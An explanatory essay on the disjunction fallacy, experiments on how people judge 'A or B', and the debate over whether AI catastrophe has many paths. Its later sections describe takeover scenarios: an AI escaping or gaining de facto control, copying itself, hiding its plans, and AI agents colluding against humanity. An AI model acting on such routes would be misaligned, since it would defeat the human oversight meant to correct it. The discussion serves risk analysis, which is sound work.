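# The disjunction fallacy and the argument that AI catastrophe has many paths

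## What probability theory says about events with many paths

The disjunction fallacy is the error of judging "A or B" to be less likely than A alone, or a broad category to be less likely than one of its members. This judgment is always wrong, because an event that can happen in several ways is at least as probable as each of those ways.

The error matters to a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers on AI risk, especially Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that any one of many separate failures would be enough to cause an AI catastrophe. If that is true, and if people also tend to underestimate the probability of such events, then common estimates of the danger are probably too low. Experiments can show how people judge events with many paths, but they cannot show whether AI catastrophe is such an event. That depends on how the technology works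 and on what its builders and governments do.

Both questions rest on the same few rules of probability.

### The extension rule

Probability theory treats an event as a set of possibilities. "It rains tomorrow", for example, includes drizzle, a brief shower and a day-long storm. If one event includes every possibility in another, the first is at least as probable as the second. This is the extension rule, which Tversky and Kahneman call the simplest qualitative law of probability in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

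The rule has two cases that matter here:

- A conjunction, "A and B", happens only if both components happen. P(A and B) is therefore at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B).
- A disjunction, "A or B or both", happens if at least one component happens. P(A or B) is therefore at least the larger of P(A) and P(B).

Probability theory uses the inclusive "or", which allows both events to happen. Carlson and Yates (1989) note in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* that "or" in everyday speech often rules out having both. For example, a parent who offers a child one dessert or another means that the child can't have both. The extension rule allows the event "A or B, but not both" to be less probable than A.

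The conjunction fallacy is the better-known violation of the rule. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice, to 142 undergraduates, and 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The effect varies with the material, however. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found it again for Linda among 1,032 participants, but not for a second character, James.

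The extension rule holds whether or not A and B are related. It is also weak, because it gives only a lower bound on the probability of a disjunction and does not indicate how far above that bound the true probability lies.

### Seven failures with a 10% chance each

Take seven possible failures, each with a 10% chance of happening. How probable is it that at least one happens?

Suppose first that the failures are independent, meaning that news of one leaves the chances of the others unchanged. Each failure has a 90% chance of not happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9 multiplied by itself seven times, or 0.9⁷, which is about 48%. The chance of at least one is the remainder:

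1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

Without independence the answer could be quite different. If the seven failures always coincide, so that one never happens without the other six, the chance of at least one is just 10%. If no two of them can ever happen together, the seven chances add up to 70%. No pattern of dependence can take the figure outside that range. The extension rule supplies the floor. The ceiling follows from the formula for two events:

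P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The probability that A or B happens is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The formula subtracts P(A and B) because adding P(A) to P(B) counts the overlap twice. The overlap cannot be negative, so the probability of A or B is at most P(A) + P(B), or 100% if that sum is larger.

If seven possible failures each have a 10% chance of happening, the average number of failures is 0.7, whether or not they depend on one another. Dependence changes how often they happen together. If no two can happen together, there is a 70% chance of exactly one failure, whereas if they always happen together, there is a 10% chance of all seven. If one failure is enough for disaster, the chance of disaster is therefore 70% in the first case and 10% in the second, because the six additional failures make no difference.

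Most real cases lie between the extremes, usually because of a common cause, a shared factor that makes several failures likely to occur together or not at all. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015), which describes software for safety engineers, gives the example of an engine that bursts and throws debris into several parts of an aircraft at once.

A common cause can also be less visible, such as the general competence of the people in charge. Suppose they are equally likely to be careful or careless. Each of the seven failures has a 2% chance if they are careful and an 18% chance if they are careless, so each still has a 10% chance on average. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁷, about 13%, if they are careful, and 1 − 0.82⁷, about 75%, if they are careless. The average of the two is 44%, compared with 52% if the failures were independent.

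| How the seven failures relate | At least one happens | None happens | All seven happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always coincide | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| They share the common cause above | 44% | 56% | about 3 in a million |
| They are independent | 52% | 48% | 1 in 10 million |
| No two can coincide | 70% | 30% | never |

That common cause is fairly strong, since it makes each failure nine times as likely in one case as in the other, yet it lowers the chance of at least one failure by only eight percentage points. A much lower chance requires the failures to be concentrated in fewer worlds. If four worlds in five have no failures, and each failure has a 50% chance in the fifth, the average chance of each failure is still 10%, but the chance of at least one drops to about 20%. Anyone who objects that the failures on a list are correlated therefore has to say how strongly.

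The common cause has the opposite effect in the last column of the table, where it makes it about thirty times more likely that all seven failures happen together. This worries designers of backup systems, where disaster requires every layer of protection to fail at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards on an AI system, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they fail only together, it is 10%, and nine of the ten add no protection. Correlation between failures therefore makes disaster more likely when it requires all of them, but less likely when one is enough.

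Engineers usually handle a shared factor by modeling it explicitly. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the basic faults that could produce it. The simplest calculations treat those faults as independent. When they are not, *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023) recommends adding the common cause to the tree as a separate item. The careful and careless cases above use the same approach, since the failures are independent once the state of the shared factor is known.

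### One future, two descriptions

The calculation for independent failures went by way of the opposite event. "At least one failure happens" is false exactly when "none of the seven happens" is true. Logicians call this De Morgan's law:

not (A or B) = (not A) and (not B)

"Any failed step means disaster" and "survival needs every step to go right" are the same statement. The first describes disaster as a disjunction of failures, and the second describes survival as a conjunction of successes. If there are seven steps and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, both descriptions give a 52% chance of disaster and a 48% chance of survival. They would still agree with each other if the steps were not independent.

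Safety engineers routinely move between the two forms. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) show how to turn a fault tree into a "success tree", whose top event is the disaster not occurring. They still prefer to work with failures, partly because people agree more easily on what counts as a crash than on what counts as a successful aircraft. They also prefer failures because most component failures are rare, and adding the probabilities of rare failures gives nearly the exact probability that at least one occurs. For seven independent failures at 0.1% each, the sum is 0.7% and the exact probability is 0.698%. At 10% each, the sum is 70% but the exact probability is about 52%.

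An event is therefore not probable just because it is disjunctive. Seven independent failures with a 1% probability each give about a 7% chance of at least one failure, while a conjunction of seven independent steps with a 99% probability each has a 93% chance of succeeding. The extension rule applies only to comparisons between an event and its own components. Someone who argues that disaster has many paths still has to say how probable those paths are.

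### Disjunctive and conjunctive risk models

Writers on catastrophic risk call a risk model disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough for disaster, and conjunctive if all of them are required. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, gives Soares's list of conditions as a disjunctive example. Its conjunctive example is a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which catastrophe from power-seeking AI requires that six conditions all hold.

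De Morgan's law restates "disaster if any condition holds" as "survival only if every condition is false". This changes both the event and the conditions, so it doesn't make a model where any one condition is enough for disaster equivalent to a model where all of them are needed. Whether one failure is enough, or something else would prevent the disaster, is a factual question about the system.

Real disasters tend to mix the two forms. In a small example from the same EA Forum entry, disaster D follows if conditions C1 and C2 both hold, or if C3 holds alone. The essay *AI doom is not only disjunctive* proposes a mixture for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. According to the essay, catastrophe from any one AGI project would need several things to go wrong together and is relatively unlikely, but there will be many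 projects over time, and a catastrophe from any one of them is enough.

In a hypothetical case where a catastrophe from one AI project requires three conditions, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, the project's risk is 12.5%. Ten such projects would have a combined risk of about 74% if they were independent. They would hardly be independent, since they would share methods, staff and regulators, so the combined risk could be a good deal lower.

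Either kind of model also depends on what its author includes. Stamatelatos and colleagues caution that a fault tree covers only the faults the analyst considers realistic. In a disjunctive model, leaving out a path makes the total probability too low. Listing one failure twice under different names and treating the two entries as independent makes it too high.

### The multiple-stage fallacy and its mirror image

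A conjunctive model can make almost anything look improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this misuse in a 2016 post, *The multiple stage fallacy*. He used an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver split Donald Trump's route to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump had passed four of the stages by the time Yudkowsky wrote. Based on Silver's figures, he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the prediction-market estimate was 74%.

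Yudkowsky allowed that a low starting figure might have been reasonable, but he found three errors in the method. First, the forecaster uses the plain probability of each stage instead of the conditional probability given that all the earlier stages happened. Second, some stages may not be necessary, because the outcome can happen without them. Third, people avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a long enough list of stages will shrink any probability to almost nothing.

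The seven-failure example illustrates the first error. Under the common cause, each step alone has a 90% chance of going right. But if six steps have gone right, that is evidence that the people involved are careful. The chance that they are careful rises from 50% to about 74%, which raises the chance that the seventh step goes right to 94%. Multiplying seven 90% chances gives a 48% chance of overall success, but the correct conditional chances, which rise from 90% to 94%, give 56%.

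Splitting an event into stages is valid in itself, because the probability of a conjunction always equals the product of the correct conditional probabilities, however many there are. Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied, in a response included in the repost of Yudkowsky's essay, that his figures were conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because one route seemed far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems fair, since one striking forecast shows that the method can go wrong but not how often. The multiple-stage fallacy is therefore most usefully defined narrowly, as splitting an event into many stages and giving each too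 low a conditional probability.

A person can use the same procedure to make disaster look probable, by splitting survival into many required steps and giving each a slightly low probability. By De Morgan's law, this is the same as listing many failures and giving each a slightly high probability, which is how TFD describes it in the EA Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. Suppose each of seven independent failures has a 5% chance, but a forecaster puts it at 10%. The chance of at least one failure then comes out at 52% instead of 30%. With twenty failures, it comes out at 88% instead of 64%. TFD adds that people rarely write out such calculations. They just say that the case for something is disjunctive, which leaves the overestimate implicit and impossible to check. The criticism applies only if the individual probabilities really are too high, and the length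 of a list doesn't show whether they are.

### Three similar names

The "disjunction effect" is separate from everything above because it is an inconsistency in choice and involves no judgment of how probable a disjunction is. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) used the name for cases where a person would choose an option if they knew an event had happened, and would also choose it if they knew the event had not happened, but turns it down before they know the outcome.

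The disjunction fallacy is an incoherent ranking of probabilities. In *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It* (Bar-Hillel and Neter, 1993), for example, people ranked a category as more likely than a broader one that contained it. Carlson and Yates distinguish coherence, or whether a person's judgments are consistent with each other, from accuracy, or whether they match the world. The fallacy is a failure of coherence, so an observer can detect it without knowing the true probabilities.

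Underestimating a disjunction means giving it a lower probability than its components imply. If someone accepts that the seven failures are independent and have a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one is 52%, so an answer of 30% is an underestimate. But it is not an example of the disjunction fallacy, because 30% is still above 10% and so satisfies the extension rule. An answer of 8% would be both an underestimate and an example of the fallacy. Identifying an underestimate can also require knowing how the person thinks the failures are related, because the component probabilities alone allow anything from 10% to 70%. If the same person thought the failures had a strong common cause, 30% could be right.

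## Experiments on how people judge "A or B"

Some experiments test whether people commit the disjunction fallacy, and many people do. Others compare people's bets or estimates with the probability implied by the event's components. People overestimate or underestimate this probability, depending largely on how the question describes the event.

### Ranking Brazil above South America

Bar-Hillel and Neter gave people short case descriptions, each with seven categories the case might belong to. The seven included nested pairs, such as Brazil and South America, or physics and natural science. One group ranked the categories by how probable it was that the case belonged to each. A second group ranked them by willingness to bet on them, a third by inclination to predict them, and a fourth by how suitable they seemed.

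Ranking Brazil above South America is a mistake when the question is about probability or bets. A bet on South America wins whenever a bet on Brazil does, and sometimes when it doesn't, so nobody should prefer Brazil for the same prize. No formal rule governs rankings by suitability. When making a prediction, a sensible person may choose "she is from Brazil" over "she is from South America" because it is more informative, even though it is more likely to be wrong.

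People ranked the smaller category above the larger one equally often in all four groups. This is evidence against the idea that people understand the extension rule but prefer to give informative answers. If they did, the people who were betting or judging probability should have made this ranking less often than the others. Representativeness explains the result better, since a person who judges by resemblance will give much the same ranking whatever the question. A description can closely match the usual picture of a Brazilian but fit the vaguer picture of a South American less well.

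The betting group makes it less likely that people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and so does a later experiment on conjunctions. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002) used bets and sentences that could only be read as conjunctions, and people made the error as often as under the usual instructions.

Bar-Hillel and Neter concede that their disjunction fallacy does not differ formally from the conjunction fallacy, because in both, people rank an event as more likely than another that includes it. They justify the new name by the kind of categories they used, such as South America, which is a union of countries that includes Brazil. The word "or" does not appear when the pair is written as "Brazil" and "South America".

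### Errors without a stereotype

People can judge an event by representativeness only if there is something for it to resemble, but Carlson and Yates found the error without supplying a character sketch. In their first experiment, 101 people recruited at a law office and the University of Michigan ranked four events: A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". A and B were unrelated. In one problem, A was that US carmakers would raise their average prices by at least $25, and B was that the Detroit Tigers would finish the baseball season with a better record than the Cleveland Indians. Between 55% and 73% of people ranked "A or B" below at least one of its components, depending on the version of the problem.

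The conjunction on the list might have distracted people from the disjunction, so Carlson and Yates replaced it with a second disjunction in their next experiment, which had 174 students. This time over 80% of the rankings contained an error.

One of the four questionnaires used the wording "A or B, or both" to test whether the errors came from the everyday reading of "or" that rules out both. The pattern of errors did not change. Only about a quarter of the students saw that wording, so a small effect could have been missed. But if misreading had caused most of the errors, the clearer wording should have removed many of them.

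Carlson and Yates propose that people average. In their model, each event has an index λ for how likely it feels, positive for likely events and negative for unlikely ones. The index of a disjunction is a weighted average of the other two:

λ(A or B) = w₁λ(A) + w₂λ(B)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, so the judged likelihood of the disjunction always falls between those of its components. In terms of probabilities, someone who gives A an 80% chance and B 20%, and weights them equally, would give "A or B" 50%, although it must be at least 80%. Carlson and Yates propose that averaging feels natural because the word "or" suggests a compromise.

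The model predicts that most people will rank the disjunction between its two components. This was the most common pattern in eight of nine comparisons in the second experiment. But many students ranked the disjunction below both components, which the model can't explain because an average can't be lower than both of the numbers averaged. Carlson and Yates point out that the questionnaire did not allow ties, so students who found all three events equally likely had to order them at random. That does not explain the students who called one component likely and the other unlikely, 11% to 34% of whom, depending on the problem, still ranked the disjunction below both. Carlson and Yates accept that no known model explains all the data, and think people use several methods.

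The ban on ties probably inflated the error rate too. If A is much more probable than B, then "A or B" is only slightly more probable than A, and a person who sees no difference has to guess. Carlson and Yates cite two earlier experiments that found many violations and three that found few. In one of those three, people who didn't follow the rule for disjunctions often gave the disjunction the same probability as its more probable component, which the extension rule allows.

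Rankings also cannot distinguish averaging from some rival explanations. Lu (2015), in *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies*, proposes that people ignore whatever two statements share and compare the rest. To compare "Linda is a feminist" with "Linda is a bank teller or a feminist", they would set aside the shared feminism and ask whether Linda seems more like a feminist or a bank teller. This account also predicts that people will rank the disjunction between its components, which was again the most common error in Lu's two experiments with versions of the Linda problem.

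### Judgments about the 2020 US election

Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, Huang and colleagues asked 1,451 Americans for 78 probability judgments each. The questions were about which candidate would win which states, for example whether Donald Trump would win Nevada or Joe Biden would win Georgia. People answered on a scale from 0 to 100, so they could give two events the same probability.

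Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, analyzed the answers of 553 of these people. They found that 57.5% of the disjunction judgments broke the extension rule. In 23% of all disjunction judgments, people rated the disjunction as less likely than either component.

These figures count a shortfall of a single point as a violation. People also gave the component probabilities in a separate block, before they saw any disjunctions, and few would remember every number, so some of the violations must be noise. One family of theories goes further and holds that people's underlying probabilities are coherent but that they report them with random error, especially for complex events.

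People who made more conjunction errors did not make more disjunction errors; the correlation was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Noise alone does not explain this well, because if general carelessness caused both errors, careless people should have made more of both. The result also means that the large literature on the Linda problem is a poor guide to who will underrate a disjunction.

Imannezhad and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 since replaced by newer models. In each of 553 runs, they told it to answer as a person with the age, sex, education and home state of one of the human participants. They let it see only its seven most recent answers, to roughly imitate human memory. GPT-5 broke the extension rule in 18.7% of its disjunction judgments and almost never rated a disjunction less likely than both of its components. Unlike people's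 errors, its conjunction and disjunction errors rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.97. Imannezhad and colleagues warn that this correlation could be an artifact of how few errors GPT-5 made.

These results show the error in a recent sample, on a subject that many of the participants presumably cared about. They are not a direct replication of Bar-Hillel and Neter or of Carlson and Yates.

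### Bets on "at least one"

*Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel that used bets on colored marbles to test whether people underestimate disjunctions. One bet paid if a red marble came up at least once in seven draws from a bag in which 10% of the marbles were red, with each marble returned before the next draw. The chance of winning was 52%, the same as the chance of at least one failure when seven independent failures each have a 10% chance. Most people preferred a bet on a single draw from a bag that was half red, which had a 50% chance of winning.

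Bar-Hillel also offered a bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red. The chance of winning was 48%, yet most people preferred this bet to the one with a 50% chance.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Most people's choice against the single draw |
|---|---|---|
| Red at least once in seven draws, 10% red | 52% | Single draw |
| Red on one draw, 50% red | 50% | (comparison bet) |
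| Red on all seven draws, 90% red | 48% | Seven draws |

Tversky and Kahneman explain both choices by anchoring, the tendency to start from a number at hand and adjust it too little. A person starts from the 10% chance of red on one draw and doesn't raise it enough, or starts from 90% and doesn't lower it enough. They conclude that people will tend to underestimate the chance of failure in complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail if any essential part does.

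A simpler explanation, that people avoid bets whose odds are hard to work out, could account for why they turned down the bet on at least one red marble, but not why they accepted the bet on seven in a row. The experiment is therefore good evidence of the direction of the error, but it provides little evidence of its size, because the bets' chances of winning differed by only two percentage points.

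Repeated risks raise the same problem outside the laboratory. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) discusses why people neglect to protect themselves against rare hazards, with seat belts as the standard example. The chance of dying on one car trip in the United States was about 1 in 3.5 million, and the chance of a disabling injury was about 1 in 100,000. Over 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving, these become about 1% and 33%. People who saw the lifetime figures were more favorable to seat belts than people who saw the single-trip figures. People apparently had not worked out the lifetime risk for themselves, although attitudes to seat belts are only indirect evidence of the probabilities they had in mind.

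### Lists of specific causes push estimates up

The marble experiments suggest that people underestimate the probability of events that can happen in many ways. In other studies, people raise their estimates when someone spells out each way, sometimes until the probabilities add up to more than 100%.

In the first of these experiments, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (*Fault Trees*, 1978, reprinted 2012) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. One group saw a full diagram, and another saw one with several branches missing. The missing causes belonged under "all other problems", so the second group's estimate for that category should have been higher by the total the first group gave the missing branches, but the difference was much smaller. Experienced garage mechanics made the same mistake as students, though they surely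 knew about batteries and ignition systems.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons. People might fail to think of the missing causes, might be unsure which category a cause belonged to, or might trust the diagram as a guide to what matters. Failure to think of the causes was a broad problem, and unclear categories could add to it.

Tversky and Koehler built a general theory on results of this kind. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, s, which stands for the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of hypothesis A rather than B is:

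P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Replacing a broad description with a list of its parts, which is called unpacking, usually increases its support. The list brings forgotten possibilities to mind and makes the others more vivid, so it can have this effect without adding new information. Suppose "disaster" and "no disaster" have equal support, so that a person judges disaster 50% likely. If a list of specific disasters doubles the support for "disaster", the judged probability of disaster rises to 2/3. If a list of ways to avoid disaster instead doubles the support for "no disaster", that probability falls to 1/3.

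In one of their experiments, people estimated the probability that a randomly chosen American death had a particular cause. Some judged "natural causes" as a whole, at 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, at 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. The same happened with unnatural causes:

| Cause of death | Judged as one category | Sum of three specific causes | Actual share |
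|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% | 8% |
| Total | 90% | 126% | 100% |

Unpacking raised both estimates. The estimate for natural causes had been too low, so it moved closer to the truth, while the estimate for unnatural causes was already too high and moved further away. A higher estimate after unpacking is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

Tversky and Koehler tested whether people took the list as a hint that the experimenter thought those causes important. They asked each person to estimate the percentage of American couples whose number of children matched the last digit of that person's own telephone number. The digit was plainly arbitrary, so it could not be a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. The effect also appeared among experts. Physicians at Stanford read about a woman with abdominal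 pain and judged the chance that her condition was something other than two named diagnoses. They put this chance at 50% when the question treated all other conditions as a single category, but their estimates for those conditions added up to 69% when the question listed further diagnoses.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports a similar effect in political forecasting. He asked experts to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. As they imagined more specific ways each outcome could happen, they raised its probability, and their totals for mutually exclusive outcomes rose well above 100%. The effect was strongest among the experts most open to different points of view, who were usually the better forecasters in his other tests.

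The 2020 election judgments show how large such an excess can get. Trump and Biden could split two states in four ways, counting those where one man wins both, and exactly one must happen, so the four probabilities should add up to 100%. Imannezhad and colleagues report that people's totals were off by an average of 125 percentage points. Because a total can't be more than 100 points too low, much of that error must have come from totals that were too high.

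Spelling out a path can also lower an estimate. Lu describes an experiment by Young and colleagues on how someone might have caught a disease, in which adding a stigmatized route, such as unprotected sex, to a list of innocuous ones made people judge the whole list less likely. *Similarity between hypotheses and evidence* (Rottenstreich and colleagues, 1999) likewise reports that certain disjunctions had less support than one of their components, and attributes this to judgments of similarity. In these cases, the added item makes the list as a whole a worse match for the evidence, and this effect of representativeness outweighs the usual effect of unpacking.

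### Applying the results to AI catastrophe

None of these studies asked about AI catastrophe. Any application to it is an extrapolation from marbles, cars, elections and causes of death.

If people average, seven paths to catastrophe with a 10% chance each would seem about 10% likely together. The correct figure is 52% if the paths are independent, and 10% only if all seven failures always happen together. The gap between 10% and 52% is much larger than any the experiments measured. Carlson and Yates had people rank pairs of events, and people may not average when given seven events with stated probabilities. If they anchor on 10% instead, their answer would fall between 10% and 52%.

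Bar-Hillel's participants also knew the contents of each bag, and the draws were independent. Someone thinking about AI has to guess the probability of each path and how the paths are related, then combine those guesses. The marble experiments concern only the last step.

Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe therefore depend a good deal on the form of the question. A person who hears only the broad question "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" may forget some paths, as the mechanics forgot parts of the car, and answer too low. A person who gives each path on a list its own number may end up too high. A list of ways things could go well should lower that estimate, and one path that sounds like science fiction could make the whole list of paths to catastrophe less convincing. Tversky and Koehler could check estimates against statistics on causes of death, but there are no such statistics for AI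 catastrophe.

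## The argument that many separate failures would each be enough

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so anyone who says that many paths lead to one has to name them and explain why they are likely. Soares did this in July 2022 by listing what would have to go right for humanity to survive AGI. By De Morgan's law, if everything on such a list is necessary for survival, a failure on any one item is enough for catastrophe.

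### What Soares thinks has to go right

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of AGI ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks that most possible futures end in ruin and that survival is a narrow target. He was writing for people who thought he saw ruin as the narrow target, one that humanity would somehow manage to hit. Some even thought he considered ruin unlikely but so harmful that it mattered anyway.

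His conditions fall into three groups. Many of them concern alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

- The state of the world: there has to be some way to use an early AGI to prevent the world's destruction, and a leading organization has to know of it and accept it. That organization also needs enough time to align its system, which probably means that it is years ahead of its rivals or that all of them hold back.
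- Technical alignment: researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. They have to do much of this work before they have an AGI to study, unless the world can avoid deploying misaligned AGI until they finish.
- The organizations that build AGI: the first teams have to care about alignment in the right way and tell real solutions from fake ones under great social and time pressure. They also have to avoid splitting up or leaking the technology.

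Soares calls this a toy model. His 90% covers only misaligned AI and leaves out misuse, because he is fairly optimistic that people who had cleared all these hurdles would behave reasonably. He also assumes that humanity has to face the alignment problem under time pressure. Humanity could avoid that, for instance by learning to run detailed simulations of human brains before anyone builds AGI, but he thinks such escapes are unlikely.

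He also says that some conditions trade off against each other, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination. For example, suppose good technical work and good coordination each have a 50% chance and are independent. The chance of survival is 25% if both are required, but 75% if either is enough. Soares gives no probability for any single condition and argues for few of them, so readers have to judge how hard each one is and whether survival requires it.

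### Who appeals to the psychology

Soares argues that ruin has many paths, and his argument doesn't depend on people being bad at judging disjunctions. He doesn't claim that they are, and he cites none of the experiments. He comes closest to psychology when he says that technical people can see that the technical work is in a bad state but imagine that policy is in good hands, and that policy people make the opposite mistake.

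Yudkowsky did appeal to the bias 14 years earlier. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) cited Tversky and Kahneman's conclusion that people underestimate the probability of disjunctions, and then called human extinction in the next century "a disjunctive event". But he meant extinction from any cause, including all the global risks covered in the book where his chapter appeared and any that nobody had foreseen. It doesn't follow that extinction by AI alone has many paths.

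He also warned about detailed reassurances, which have the same structure as Soares's list. Someone might say that a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one could be fatal. His example was the claim that nobody needs to worry about war with nanotechnology, because a UN commission would develop it first, stop it from spreading until a defense existed, and keep this up indefinitely. The detail makes the story more convincing even though each added requirement makes it less likely to come true.

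Kaj Sotala, who has written most systematically about disjunctive AI risk, does not use the bias either. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) responds to critics who find one doubtful premise in a story about AI takeover and then dismiss the whole danger. Sotala argues that if one route to disaster is blocked, others remain. An AI might become powerful by rapidly improving itself, or people might gradually hand control of companies and governments to AI systems. An AI might also be good at just one dangerous thing, such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people.

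Sotala also lists several ways an AI could gain the freedom to act. It might escape, or its makers might release it for profit, out of moral concern, or because they wrongly trust it. It might also stay formally confined but make the decisions in practice, because nobody dares to overrule advice that has always been right. He counts anything that could kill ten million people or more as a catastrophe, so an AI could cause one without being able to conquer the world.

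This makes it much harder to dismiss the danger by disputing one scenario, but it doesn't make the whole argument disjunctive. Sotala separates the claim that AI could become capable of great harm from the claim that it could have values that lead it to do harm. His chapter is about the first, and the fault tree he builds on requires both. If the chance of harmful values were 20%, no number of routes to power could raise the combined chance above 20%. The routes also overlap. Sotala noted in an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), that a surplus of computing hardware could help AI design faster hardware, which could then help it design smarter AI. Three routes that tend to occur together add less to the total chance than three independent ones.

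### Correlation and human competence

Soares raises and accepts the objection that the items on his list are correlated, and he attributes the correlation to humanity's general competence. A civilization that can solve one of these problems can probably solve the others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances, and adding problems to the list can't reduce the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence.

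Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of becoming highly competent about AGI, and an 80% chance of surviving if it does. Its overall chance of survival is then at least 16%, even if it would never survive otherwise. Someone who puts the chance of ruin above 90% has to think that competence is less likely than this, or that it would help less.

Soares thinks humanity is unlikely to handle AGI competently. His main evidence is the US government's response to COVID-19. By his account, the government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and told citizens not to use such equipment. He adds that few AI researchers work on alignment, and says most of those who do are not even trying to address the lethal problems. He says his whole argument would fail if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

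The length of his list therefore matters less than it first appears, because most of the pessimism comes from one judgment about people. COVID is also weak evidence for such a broad judgment. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, contrasts the quick reaction to COVID with the slow one to climate change. He concludes that governments can respond on very different timescales. A quick response can still be a bad one, so Barak and Soares may both be right about COVID. But if competence varies this much between problems, a poor record on one is weaker evidence about the next.

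### Would a misaligned AI win?

Every item on Soares's list is about preventing a misaligned AGI. In a comment below the post, a reader called titotal objected that the argument was missing the premise that such an AGI would defeat humanity. Soares seemed to take this as nearly certain without saying so. The reader added that an AI could do things people don't want without causing human extinction.

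The missing premise matters to the arithmetic. If ruin requires both that alignment fails and that the failure is fatal, then:

P(ruin) = P(alignment fails) × P(ruin, given that alignment fails)

If alignment has a 95% chance of failing and half of all failures are fatal, the chance of ruin is about 48%. The chance of ruin can exceed 90% only if the chance that alignment fails and the chance that a failure is fatal both exceed 90%. A longer list of ways for alignment to fail raises only the chance that it fails.

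Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar because evolution never selected people for science, and the average person can't quickly multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed some 2,500 years of human thought about the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He called this a strong hint about science rather than a proof.

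His reply strongly supports the claim that AI could outthink people, and AI's later results in mathematics have done much to confirm that claim. But the reply doesn't show that the first dangerous system would win. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the journalist Jakub Kraus (2025) makes this point about Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He notes that a hostile AI would need to steal a copy of itself, hide its plans and get access to laboratories, and that people can make each of these harder. It might also face billions of other AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that those agents might collude with it, since nobody would know how to keep them on humanity's side. Whether other AI systems would help people therefore depends on how hard alignment is, so the two probabilities in the formula can't be estimated separately.

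### Image generators should have failed

Image generators offer another example of the multiple-stage fallacy. They work well, but before they existed, someone could have argued that AI would never make pictures people enjoy. A model would have to learn what hands look like, then birds, then which colors go together and which compositions please the eye. If there were two dozen such requirements, each independent and with a 95% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be only 29%. But the requirements were not independent, because the same training that taught a model about hands also taught it about birds.

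Soares's list, which has about fifteen main items, is open to the same suspicion. He doesn't multiply probabilities, but if the items were independent and all necessary, an 86% chance of success at each would give humanity about a 10% chance of survival.

The usual reply is that image generators didn't succeed at the first attempt. Early ones produced strange pictures, and developers were able to improve them over many versions because a bad picture does no great harm. If the first serious failure of a powerful AI killed everyone, nobody could learn from it.

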